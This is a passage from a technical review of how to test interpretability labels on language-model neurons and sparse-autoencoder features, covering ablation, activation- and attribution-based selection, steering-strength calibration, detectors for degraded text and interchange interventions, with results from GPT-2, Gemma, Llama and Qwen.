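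The evidence comes mainly from one task, with the answer read at a single token, and from components chosen for their truth-related vocabulary. In a smaller test, GPT-2 small had to supply the right name in a sentence. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach fitted the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out backup components that stay idle until an ablation activates them.

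The ten extra number units in the LSTM are an example of redundancy, since they carry the subject's number whether or not the long-range units are present. An experimenter can distinguish redundant units from counterweights and true backups by measuring the remaining component's effect before and after the ablation. In the intact model, a redundant unit already helps, a counterweight hinders, and a true backup does almost nothing.

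### Reading a null result

If removing a neuron labelled "years" does not change how a model completes "The year after 2023 is", the label may be wrong, but several other explanations need to be ruled out first.

| Possible explanation | Further test |
|---|---|
| The neuron is inactive on the test prompts | Record its activation and find prompts that activate it |
| The measure is insensitive | Use the score gap, and check that removing a group known to matter changes it |
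| Other units carry the same information | Remove the likely backups too, and compare with random sets of the same size |
| The label is wrong about the neuron's role | Look for damage to other behaviours |

The activation check should come first because it takes the least work. The experimenter should also check that the replacement value differs from the original, since a value resampled from another prompt about 2023 might be almost the same.

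A better measure or harder prompts may reveal an effect that an earlier test missed. Removing Munigety's fifteen name features measurably changed scores, although the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. Removing the LSTM's singular unit had little effect on natural text but a large effect on sentences with a misleading noun.

Backups are harder to rule out because nobody can try every combination. The LSTM has only 1,300 units, but there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose twelve of them. Sajjad and colleagues list several search methods that avoid this, all approximate. Lakretz and colleagues could narrow the search to units with different outgoing weights to singular and plural verbs, since units that affect verb number should have them. For "years", the experimenter could look for neurons that push the same output tokens as the labelled neuron.

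If the null result persists after these tests, the experimenter should check whether removing the neuron affects other behaviours. If removing it makes the model worse at prices but not at dates, the label misses what the neuron contributes, even if years activate it. If removing it damages nothing, the model may make little use of the neuron's response to years. Either possibility could also explain Huang and colleagues' failure to find effects from single labelled neurons.

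### Neurons chosen by their effects

The experiments in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* worked in the opposite direction. The researchers first estimated which neurons affected the output, and then looked at their labels. They used pairs of openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", with the score gap between "are" and "is" as the measure. Each neuron received an estimated effect:

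score = (activation on the first opening − activation on the second) × (change in the gap per unit of activation)

They calculated the second factor in a single backward pass through a simplified version of the model, in which linear approximations replaced the nonlinear steps. For each of four sentence types, they averaged the scores over 300 pairs and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They then tested the selection in the unmodified model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 40 new pairs. The test replaced the activation of every other MLP neuron with its mean:

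faithfulness = (gap with the chosen neurons kept − gap with none kept) / (gap in the intact model − gap with none kept)

About 200 neurons were enough to bring this value close to 1. Ablating those neurons and keeping the rest removed nearly all of the gap. Together, the neurons were therefore nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for choosing the verb form in these sentences. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, although the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two neurons. The test left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons don't perform the task alone. It took about as many sparse-autoencoder features to do as well.

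The experiment doesn't show that labels would have found these neurons. The researchers examined a larger set of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have" and compared automatic labels with their own reading of the text that activated the neurons.

| Neuron | Automatic label | Pattern the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, 4140 | words for qualities or categories | plural nouns in several languages |
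| Layer 19, 12056 | direct references to objects or concepts | plural subjects in English |
| Layer 30, 11158 | "it" and "may" | "it", as a singular pronoun |

(For each neuron, the table describes activations of one sign. These neurons can also take values of the opposite sign, which have separate labels.)

Searching the automatic labels for "plural" would have found neuron 4140 only through the label for its opposite sign, which mentions a plural suffix. The labels in the table barely indicate that the other two neurons track singular and plural. The mismatch was even larger for addition, where one neuron's estimated effect separated sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly (AUC 0.999), but its label was about the word "and" before lists. That label may correctly describe some text that activates the neuron, but it gives no reason to test the neuron on arithmetic.

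In another experiment, the labels were more informative. The researchers asked the instruction-tuned version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. 257 neurons had a large enough estimated effect. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

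They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model answer with the capital of a different state, as one would expect if those neurons carry the result of the city-to-state step. Scaling five of the six groups changed the top answer in ways that fitted their labels, but scaling the remaining group, six "state" neurons, did not change it.

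The match is impressive, but the procedure favoured it. Every candidate already had a large estimated effect, and the researchers kept only 9%, chosen partly because their labels made sense. They also chose one factor for each group, and a negative factor reverses an activation instead of just removing it. The result shows that some influential neurons have labels that fit their effects, but not how often a neuron labelled "Texas" affects questions about Texas. To measure that, an experimenter would need to gather every neuron with a Texas label, including those with no estimated effect, and ablate them on a range of questions.

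### Neurons chosen by their activations

Most labels come from activations, so it would help to know whether activations are also a good guide to which neurons matter. The audit *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) compared ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number inside an attention or MLP layer. The audit set the lowest-ranked 30% of rows to zero, and in a separate run the highest-ranked 30%. If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm to the model, and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot.

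They measured harm by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Ranking | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 | 8.3 million |

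The last two are attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to a prediction. Removing the rows that ranked as unimportant by activation left Llama 3.1 worse than uniform guessing over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Yet the activation rankings from 8 and 128 text samples were very consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.913 for relevance propagation.

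Part of the difference comes from which layers the removed rows were in, since the audit ranked rows from all layers together. Eswar and colleagues tested this by removing random rows while keeping the number removed from each layer the same as in the attribution rankings. With the layer counts from relevance propagation, random rows gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from the rows selected by the method itself. Its advantage over the activation ranking on this measure therefore seems to come from choosing the right layers. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, random rows gave 1,301, compared with 98 for the method's own selection, so the choice of rows within layers mattered a great deal.

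The audit used no labels, so it is only indirect evidence about them. The average size of an activation is also a crude statistic, and labels don't describe it. A "years" neuron may have a low average because years are rare. A better measure would be the difference in activation between text with years and text without them. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed their core neurons through a similar difference, between true and false statements, and those neurons turned out to have large effects.

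The choice of measure can affect such comparisons, as studies of emotion in language models show. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, ranked neurons in a 28-layer model by their activation multiplied by how strongly their outgoing weights push towards an internal "emotion direction". Removing the top two to four neurons in each layer caused most of the fall along that direction, and removing up to 128 added little. But some fall was almost guaranteed, because they had used the same direction to rank the neurons. Measuring the emotion in the text the model wrote after the ablation would have been a more independent test. Wang and colleagues also report that an earlier group masked "emotion neurons" chosen by activation and found trivial or inconsistent changes. That group studied how models recognise emotion, so the difference in results may be due to the task as well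 as the way the neurons were chosen.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi et al., October 2026) provides better evidence that selecting neurons by their activation can work, at least for large groups. Liu, Joshi and colleagues scored texts from 1 to 5 for narrativity, the degree to which a text reads like a story. The score averages ratings for agency, sequence of events and world-building. They selected every neuron whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity, then ablated the whole set and measured the rise in loss on 394 separate texts rated by people.

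| Model | Neurons removed | Correlation of loss increase with narrativity | Same, for random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,534 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,470 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,157 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The effect also appeared in text that the models wrote. Removing the narrative neurons lowered the score of Llama's stories for the sequence of events by 0.78 points, while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.09. But removing the narrative neurons had little effect on a test of choosing the right ending for an English story. Compared with removing random neurons, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in Gemma and raised it by 0.3 in Llama, a change within the margin of error.

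Removing sparse-autoencoder features chosen in the same way had larger effects, lowering accuracy on the story endings by 9.1 points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama, again relative to random removal. Many of the features had existing labels that mentioned action, emotion or characters, but others were labelled as responding to punctuation and the ends of sentences. Liu and colleagues also grouped the features by the part of narrativity that their activations tracked best. In both models, removing the "agency" group reduced scores for the sequence of events more than removing the "event" group did. The activations were useful for finding features that matter to stories, but less reliable for determining what each group contributes.

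The sets are also too large to support a label on any one neuron. Stories contain many pronouns, past-tense verbs and lines of dialogue, and neurons that respond to these features could produce the same correlations without representing narrative. One could test this by comparing the ablation's effect on stories with its effect on factual reports that use pronouns and the past tense equally often. If the ablation still raised the loss more on the stories, "narrative" would describe the set better than a list of grammatical features.

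## Amplifying a labelled unit

Amplification tests a label's claim about the model's output, for example that raising a "years" neuron's activation makes the model write about years. The test is easy to run, but its results are hard to interpret because increasing almost any unit's activation enough changes the text, and increasing it further ruins the text.

### How to run the test

The experimenter starts with prompts unrelated to the label, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe. They raise the unit's activation at every token, let the model write an answer, and measure how often the labelled concept appears and whether the text still makes sense. They repeat this without amplification, and with other units amplified equally strongly.

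For a sparse-autoencoder feature, the usual intervention is

h′ = h + c·ŵ

Here h is the list of numbers in the residual stream, ŵ is the feature's direction rescaled to a length of one (its squared entries sum to one), and c is the strength. A negative c pushes in the opposite direction.

Adding δ to a neuron's activation adds δ times the neuron's outgoing weights to the residual stream. Clamping the activation to a fixed value removes its natural variation across tokens. Multiplying the activation, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, keeps that variation but has no effect when the activation is zero.

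Some neurons have much larger outgoing weights than others, so the same δ can be a small push for one and a large push for another. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, correct for this with

δ = d × (typical length of the stream) / (length of the neuron's outgoing weights)

where d is the dose. If the stream's typical length is 40, a dose of 0.3 should add a push of length 12. A neuron whose outgoing weights have a length of 0.5 needs δ = 24 for this, while one with a length of 2 needs only δ = 6.

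### Choosing a strength

Amplifying a unit more strongly usually makes the text express more of the concept, until the text begins to degrade. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used steering to make a model ask particular kinds of question. For all seven kinds, the questions fitted the target better as the steering strength rose, but large strengths made them less fluent.

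One option is to use the same strength for every unit, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) did with a strength of 5. A feature that needs a strength of 8 will then fail however good its label is. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead tried strengths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 on each feature, went as high as 50 if the text hadn't changed at all, and kept each feature's best score. This is fairer to features that are hard to steer, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so any control features need the same number of attempts.

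Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how much the required steering strength varies between features. They steered features linked to refusing harmful requests at strengths from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the lowest strength at which each one raised the model's refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 23 of the 100 features reached this threshold at a strength of 2, another 39 at 3, 25 at 5 and one at 10. The other 12 never reached it. A test at a fixed strength of 2 would have missed the 65 features that worked only at higher strengths. Across the layers and models in their main comparison, the share of features that never reached the threshold ranged from zero to 46%.

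These results cover only refusals. The researchers detected them with a list of phrases that missed over 40% of them, so the true thresholds are probably lower. The features had also passed an earlier check that they affected the output, so the required strength may vary even more among labelled features in general.

Features with directions close to those of other features tended to need less steering strength, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering one feature also pushes the model along similar directions. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of the others. A feature may therefore pass an amplification test partly because of its neighbours' effects.

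### Matching strengths before comparing units

The same strength can be a much larger push, relative to the residual stream, in one model or layer than in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that the average length of the residual stream at the steered layers was 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A strength of 10 therefore adds a push 29% as long as the stream in Llama, but only 0.6% as long in Qwen. Khan and colleagues estimate that their strengths applied about 2.5 times as much force in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B as in layer 22, and the text collapsed when they steered at layer 24.

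If one unit is pushed harder than another, a difference in their effects is weak evidence about their labels. The experimenter can match the lengths of the pushes or how much each push changes the model's next-token probabilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that this choice can affect the conclusion. They made slightly different versions of the same push from one group of features that affects the choice between "is" and "are". They rescaled each version to match a reference push and checked how far its effect on the two verbs still differed from the reference.

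On 304 inputs to Llama, matching the total length left an average difference of 0.18 logits, while matching the change in probabilities left 0.02. The reference push switched the model's preferred verb on 175 inputs. Matching the total length lost 11 of these switches, and matching the change in probabilities kept them all. But on 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself" in another model, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

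Matching units by how much they change the output probabilities also causes a problem when testing labels, because those probabilities include the words used to measure a label's effect. Weakening one unit's amplification until it changes the output as little as another's may remove part of a real difference between the units. Setting the strengths on neutral prompts and running the test on different prompts would reduce this problem.

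### Inserting trees and doors into pictures

Some of the earliest amplification tests used image generators. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators trained on scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms in *GAN Dissection*.

They used a second network to mark which pixels of the generated pictures showed which objects. They then labelled each unit with the object whose pixels best matched the region where the unit was active. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours and shapes, with an intersection over union of 0.34. These labels describe the generator's output, but they show only that a unit is active where the object appears.

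To test for a causal effect, Bau and colleagues searched for sets of 20 units, out of 512 in a layer, that had the largest effect on an object:

effect = (amount of the object with the units switched on) − (amount with the units set to zero)

GAN Dissection switched each unit on by setting it to its average activation at places where the object named in its label appears. In church scenes, setting the "tree" units to zero removed trees but left the buildings, and switching them on elsewhere added trees that suited their surroundings.

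The effect of the "door" units depended on where Bau and colleagues switched them on. On a building, especially where there were already windows or bricks, a door appeared with a size, angle and style that suited the wall. An existing door could become larger. In the sky or on a tree, no door appeared. They followed the change through the generator's later layers and found that it had a larger effect on buildings than near trees or sky. Testing only patches of sky would have led to the wrong conclusion that these units don't produce doors. Similarly, a "years" neuron might produce years in a biography but not in a poem, so tests of a language model should also include some prompts where the concept would be plausible.

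How well removal worked also depended on the scene. Setting 20 units to zero erased most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room and windows as essential to a bedroom.

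The search began with the units whose labels fitted best but then selected units by their effects. Its success shows that a small group of units controls doors, but not how often a single unit labelled "door" does. Another experiment in the same study is closer to a test of labels, because the researchers chose units by what they appeared to represent and removing them had the predicted effect. They looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit and picked 20 units whose pictures had visible flaws. Setting these units to zero reduced the pictures' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% after random removal.

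### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. They found one unit whose value tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that value alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

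Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. One review written at +1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one written at −1 included the words "a waste of time and money". All the −1 reviews contained negative sentences, but some also had positive ones, such as "Great little item." The researchers suggest these positive sentences may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

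The samples support the output claim for this unit, since reversing its value reversed the general tone of the text. But the paper gives only a handful of samples and no success rate, so it doesn't show how reliable the effect is. It also doesn't compare this unit with others, though random units are unlikely to have produced such a clear contrast.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested how much sentiment classification depends on the sentiment neuron. They trained a simple classifier on the language model's final values for each review, using all the units, all except that neuron, or that neuron alone.

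| Test set | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Short film reviews | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| Full-length film reviews | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and it raised accuracy slightly on the first set. On that set, classifiers using 100 random units also usually did better than one using the sentiment neuron alone. The other units together therefore carry nearly all the sentiment information the classifier needs.

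However, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the inputs of a separate classifier, which they then retrained, and left the language model unchanged. The result shows that other units also encode sentiment, but not whether the model uses them when it generates text. A test of the necessity claim would set the neuron to a neutral value while the model processes the first half of a review, then measure how well it predicts the positive or negative words in the second half.

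"Sentiment of the most recent text" seems a better label for this neuron than "sentiment of the review". When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every sentence in the first test set, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. That result doesn't isolate this neuron, but Radford and colleagues had already described the neuron as tracking the local sentiment of a review as the model reads it.

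### Making a chatbot more distant

Chawla and Dhiman ran a more controlled test in November 2026 on Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers of 9,216 MLP neurons each. To make a fictional chat character friendly but guarded, they first tried amplifying four labelled neurons from a public catalogue for steering. Amplifying "Partner" inserted words such as "partner", and amplifying "Sleepy" added content about sleep, as the labels suggest. Amplifying "Second Guesser" made the model echo the prompt or drop the character, and amplifying "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense. The last two results are weak evidence against the labels, because the researchers report only one amplification strength and a different one might have worked better.

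None of the four gave the style they wanted, so they wrote eight pairs of guarded and eager replies and looked for neurons whose activations differed between them. After trying several candidates, they chose neuron 7515 in layer 9. Three language models then rated replies to new prompts for distance on a scale of 1 to 5. Replies steered with this neuron at a dose of 0.3 scored between 2.58 and 2.96, compared with 1.08 to 1.17 without steering. Replies steered with three random neurons from the same layer, at the same dose, scored between 1.17 and 2.00. Because the random neurons also made the character somewhat more distant, comparing only with the unsteered model would have overstated the effect specific to neuron 7515.

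At a dose of 0.5 the replies became vaguer instead of colder, and coherence fell. When the researchers asked the character for 9 times 6 at a dose of 0.3, it gave the right answer in only one of three trials, compared with eight of nine for the random neurons. Every number it gave was correct, but it sometimes replied "Who cares about math" instead of answering. On ordinary tasks without the character prompt, the neuron had much less effect on warmth. In a blind comparison, a human reviewer judged many pairs of replies equally distant, but where the reviewer saw a difference, it favoured the chosen neuron. These results support "distance" as a description of what the neuron does for this character, but not as a general label.

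### Why repetition detectors miss damaged text

Studies of steering often use an automatic rule to discard broken text. The standard detector in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study flagged an answer if it had fewer than 20 characters, repeated a word at least six times in a row, or repeated a character at least 21 times in a row. This rule would flag "deep deep deep deep deep deep" but not a paragraph that repeatedly used the phrase "I ponder on the nature of".

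They therefore also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8. Longer texts and recipes repeat more words, so they divided each result by the diversity of unsteered answers to the same prompts. A ratio of 1 means steering didn't change diversity. In one of their tests the ratio fell to 0.35, but the standard detector flagged none of the answers.

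Diversity scores can also miss damage. In another test, the detector flagged 54.2% of answers even though their average diversity was 1.17 times the baseline. The two checks detect different kinds of damage, and neither shows whether a varied paragraph makes sense. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen didn't have people rate the text, so acceptable scores on both checks are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

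Another common measure is how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. This can mislead, because repeated phrases are easy to predict, while a coherent change of style is surprising. One feature produced a string of comma-separated words that was only 1.3 times as surprising as normal text. Another produced a real change of voice, with some fluent answers, that was 6.8 times as surprising. A limit of twice the baseline accepted the string of words and rejected the change of voice. Khan and colleagues' coherence filter combines repetition rules with a limit on surprise, so it could also let recycled phrases through.

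### The "AI self-disclaimer" feature

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used these checks to test whether a label still fits a feature at different strengths. The label for feature 3997 in Gemma 2 2B mentions "AI self-disclaimer" and comparisons between AI and humans. The text that activates the feature most includes statements that a language model doesn't have feelings or opinions. The researchers asked the model three personal questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and sampled 12 answers to each at every strength.

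| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers in a "we" voice | Flagged as broken | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% | 0.36 |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% | 1 |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.89 |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.51 |

At −200, the model began an answer with "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The text was about as varied as normal, and 88.9% of the answers repeated no five-word sequence and met a minimum standard for diversity. The fall in disclaimers fits the label, but the "we" voice could not be predicted from it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature in its usual range but does not cover every effect its direction can have.

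They describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but their figures suggest that the two often appeared together. All 36 answers at −200 had the "we" voice, and 22 of them also contained a disclaimer. The evidence is limited to three prompts. A strength of −200 also does more than switch the feature off. The feature's own activation can't fall below zero, but the intervention subtracts its direction from the residual stream beyond that point.

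Positive strengths test the output claim more directly, but they couldn't show much on these prompts because 97.2% of answers already contained a disclaimer. The researchers also amplified the feature while asking for a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre, but the text broke down before the feature's vocabulary appeared cleanly. The fall in disclaimers at −200 therefore gives the label some support, but amplification gives it none.

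A similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B gave a less coherent result. On questions such as "Are you sentient?", 87.5% of normal answers contained a disclaimer. Raising the feature to +500 lowered this to 34.4%, the opposite of what its "AI self-disclaimer" label predicts. The model wrote about deep contemplation and introspection instead. The standard detector flagged none of these answers, but their diversity was 0.46 of normal, and 12 of 96 passed the stricter check for repeated phrases, compared with 89 before steering. Steering clearly changed the vocabulary, but only a minority of the answers show a coherent second voice.

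Amplifying another Qwen feature, for humans creating art, raised the share of answers with philosophical words from 50.0% to 98.6% at +500, and the text mostly stayed free of loops. Amplifying a feature labelled "metaphysical questions" lowered the share from 48.6% to 1.4% at +1000. But 88.9% of those answers were broken, so the words had disappeared along with the rest of the meaning, and the drop doesn't show a switch to another subject.

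Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 Qwen features most closely linked to this kind of personal, philosophical answer, generating 12,000 answers in all. Using a rule fixed in advance, they looked for features whose usual vocabulary disappeared while the text stayed coherent. The rule flagged one feature, but its answers were words separated by commas. They also searched for any large change in the nouns the model used. Reviewers rejected all ten leading candidates from that search as damaged text, so the screen found no further coherent switch.

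This doesn't mean such switches are rare. At the strengths that changed Qwen's style, its text was usually already repetitive, so the researchers were unlikely to find a coherent switch. The rule also couldn't detect the original Qwen case, where the vocabulary the rule tracked became more common. They didn't run the screen on Gemma or Llama, whose text stayed more varied at useful strengths.

The clearest support for an output claim came from Llama. When a feature labelled as encyclopedic writing about AI capabilities was amplified, related words appeared in 80% of soup recipes, 60% of engine explanations and 50% of tyre instructions. None of the answers contained these words without steering. Diversity was 1.09 times normal, and 83.3% of the answers passed the stricter check. An answer counted if it contained any of nine words, including "human" and "experience", so the result shows a change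 in vocabulary more clearly than a change in subject.

### Joint steering and random directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered three Qwen features together by adding up their directions. The labels were "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Adding three pushes makes a longer one. If each direction has a length of one, the length of their sum is

√(3 + 2 × (sum of the three pairwise cosines)) = √(3 + 2 × 0.328) ≈ 1.91

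A cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Joint steering at a strength of 500 therefore applies a push of about 955, so it is fairer to compare it with steering a single feature at about 1,000.

This correction changes one of the main results. At +500, joint steering brought philosophical words into 88.9% of the practical answers, such as recipes, while the philosophy feature alone brought them into none. At +1000, the philosophy feature alone brought them into 55.6%, so much of the apparent advantage of joint steering came from the stronger push. Diversity was below 0.4 of normal both with joint steering and with the philosophy feature alone at +1000. These tests therefore show that the features bring in certain words, but not that the model can write a coherent philosophical recipe.

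Pushing all three features in the negative direction at −500 left some recipes with their headings and layout but replaced the content with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+". To check whether any push of this size would do the same, the researchers tried 50 random directions, matching the pushes by how much they lengthened the residual stream and how far they turned it from its original direction.

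| Push | Length of the stream relative to normal | Answers with invented codes |
|---|---|---|
| Three features together, −500 | 1.50 | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1.57 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions, −1000 | 1.58 | 6 of 2,400 |

(The cosine with the original stream was 0.64 in every case.)

The difference between the joint push and the random ones is too large to be chance, and most of the six random cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The difference between the joint push and the single feature is less certain. Five other sets of three features, matched for the length of their combined push, produced no codes in 360 answers, so the codes seem to depend on these three features and not just on the size of the push or the number of features.

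But the standard detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of the other sets' answers as broken, compared with 4.2% for the original three. Random directions in Qwen also reduced diversity to 0.65 of normal, the same as the philosophy feature alone. A random push is therefore a useful comparison, but the experimenter can't assume it has no effect.

In the other two models, random directions did less damage than features. A joint push on three Gemma features broke 58.3% of practical answers, while random pushes of the same size broke 1.7%. In Llama, a negative push on three features broke 20.8%, a push of about the same size on one feature broke 12.5%, and random pushes of that size broke none. A labelled feature can therefore have a much larger effect than a random direction because the model uses that feature's direction, even if the label is wrong. Comparing the feature with other features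 tests the label better, because the autoencoder also learned those directions from the model's activations.

### Results that support the output claim

| Result of raising the activation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The concept appears in coherent text on unrelated prompts, and matched pushes on other units don't produce it | The output claim is right |
| The concept appears coherently, but only where it suits the context | A narrower output claim is right |
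| Words linked to the concept appear in repetitive text | The unit promotes those words, but perhaps not the concept |
| The concept becomes rarer while the text stays coherent | The label is wrong or incomplete |
| The concept becomes rarer as the text breaks down | The push was too strong to test the label |
| Matched pushes on other units have the same effect | The effect is not specific to this unit |
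| Nothing changes | The label may be wrong, or the strength or prompts may be unsuitable |

Even the first result may not describe what the unit does in normal use, because amplification can push it far beyond its usual activations. The Qwen philosophy feature averaged only about 12 higher on philosophical answers than on practical ones, but it was steered at strengths of 500 and 1,000. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the average includes tokens where the feature was inactive, but the gap is very large. The GAN experiments instead set each unit to its average activation at places where the object appeared. For a language model, an experimenter could record the unit's highest activation on ordinary text and start with strengths below it. If the concept becomes more common at those strengths, the unit probably has the same effect without steering.

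## Replacing a unit's activation with a predicted or borrowed value

An interchange intervention gives a unit the value it had on another input, so the unit stays within its usual range, unlike under strong amplification. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate attributes such as a city's country and its language, uses these swaps because most other interventions set values that no input would produce. A swap also tests a label more exactly than ablation does, because we can use the label to predict which new answer should appear.

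### Predicting the new answer

Huang and colleagues call the prompt that the model runs on the base input b, and the prompt that supplies the unit's activation the source input s. They count the swap as a success if

answer from M(b; a ← a(s)) = answer from M(s)

In the "years" example, b is "The year after 2023 is", s is "The year after 2000 is", and the predicted answer is 2001.

A wrong answer alone is weaker evidence for a label than the specific answer the label predicts. Suppose that disturbing a unit makes the model choose at random among 100 plausible years. Ablating the unit would then make 99% of the model's correct answers wrong, which looks like strong support for the label "years", but swapping in a borrowed value would produce the predicted year only 1% of the time. Resample ablation can use the same borrowed value, but an ablation study measures only the loss of accuracy, so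 it would not show how often the model gives the predicted year.

The test is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one component. It is also a simple case of causal abstraction, which compares the network with a step-by-step algorithm. The experimenter changes one variable in the algorithm, replaces the activation of the matching component in the network, and checks whether both give the same answer.

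*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example from addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a component of the network holds the carried digit, replacing its value with the one from 30 + 47 should change the network's answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32. The network can't have copied 32 from the other sum, whose answer is 77.

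The year test can't rule out such copying. A unit near the output that makes the model say "2001" would pass, just like one that represents the year 2000. *MIB* separates these possibilities in multiple-choice questions by changing both the position of the right answer and the letters of the choices. Suppose the base question has choices A to D, and the source question has choices W to Z with the third one correct. Swapping a component that holds the answer's position should make the model answer C, while swapping one that holds the answer's letter should make it answer Y.

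Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the swap gives the predicted answer. It needs a baseline because the predicted answer is sometimes the same as the original one. In a task where the answer is "he" or "she", both inputs have the same answer in about half of randomly chosen pairs, so a swap with no effect would score about 50%.

### The experiment on GPT-2 XL

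Huang and colleagues applied this test to OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total, and wrote two tasks for each concept.

| Concept | Share of all labels | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | convert miles to kilometres | say whether one year comes after another |
| Verbs | 9% | put a verb into the past tense | tell whether a verb takes an object |
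| Locations | 4% | name a country's capital | name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | choose the right pronoun | recall a politician's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | choose the tense that fits the time | name the next day of the week |
| Plural endings | 0.1% | choose the right verb form | choose the right pronoun |

(The "year after" question illustrates the method but is not one of the twelve tasks.)

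For each task, they found at least 30 words or phrases to fill the blank in a template and checked that GPT-2 XL answered correctly with every one. They then formed 256 random pairs of the completed prompts. They swapped activations at the word that filled the blank in the first 24 layers, and at the last token, where the model produces its answer, in later layers.

In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons by how confidently OpenAI's method assigned them the concept, swapped the activations of the top K% together, and measured the accuracy for K from 1 to 100. They compared this with swapping the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and with the correlation baseline, which picks the neurons whose activations best track the concept in the test prompts.

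On most tasks, neurons ranked by their labels did about as well as random ones. On numbers, they did better than random ones but remained far below the correlation baseline. Accuracy rose with the number of neurons swapped, and swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect on all the tasks. In the middle and later layers, the researchers saw effects only when they swapped neurons in several consecutive layers together.

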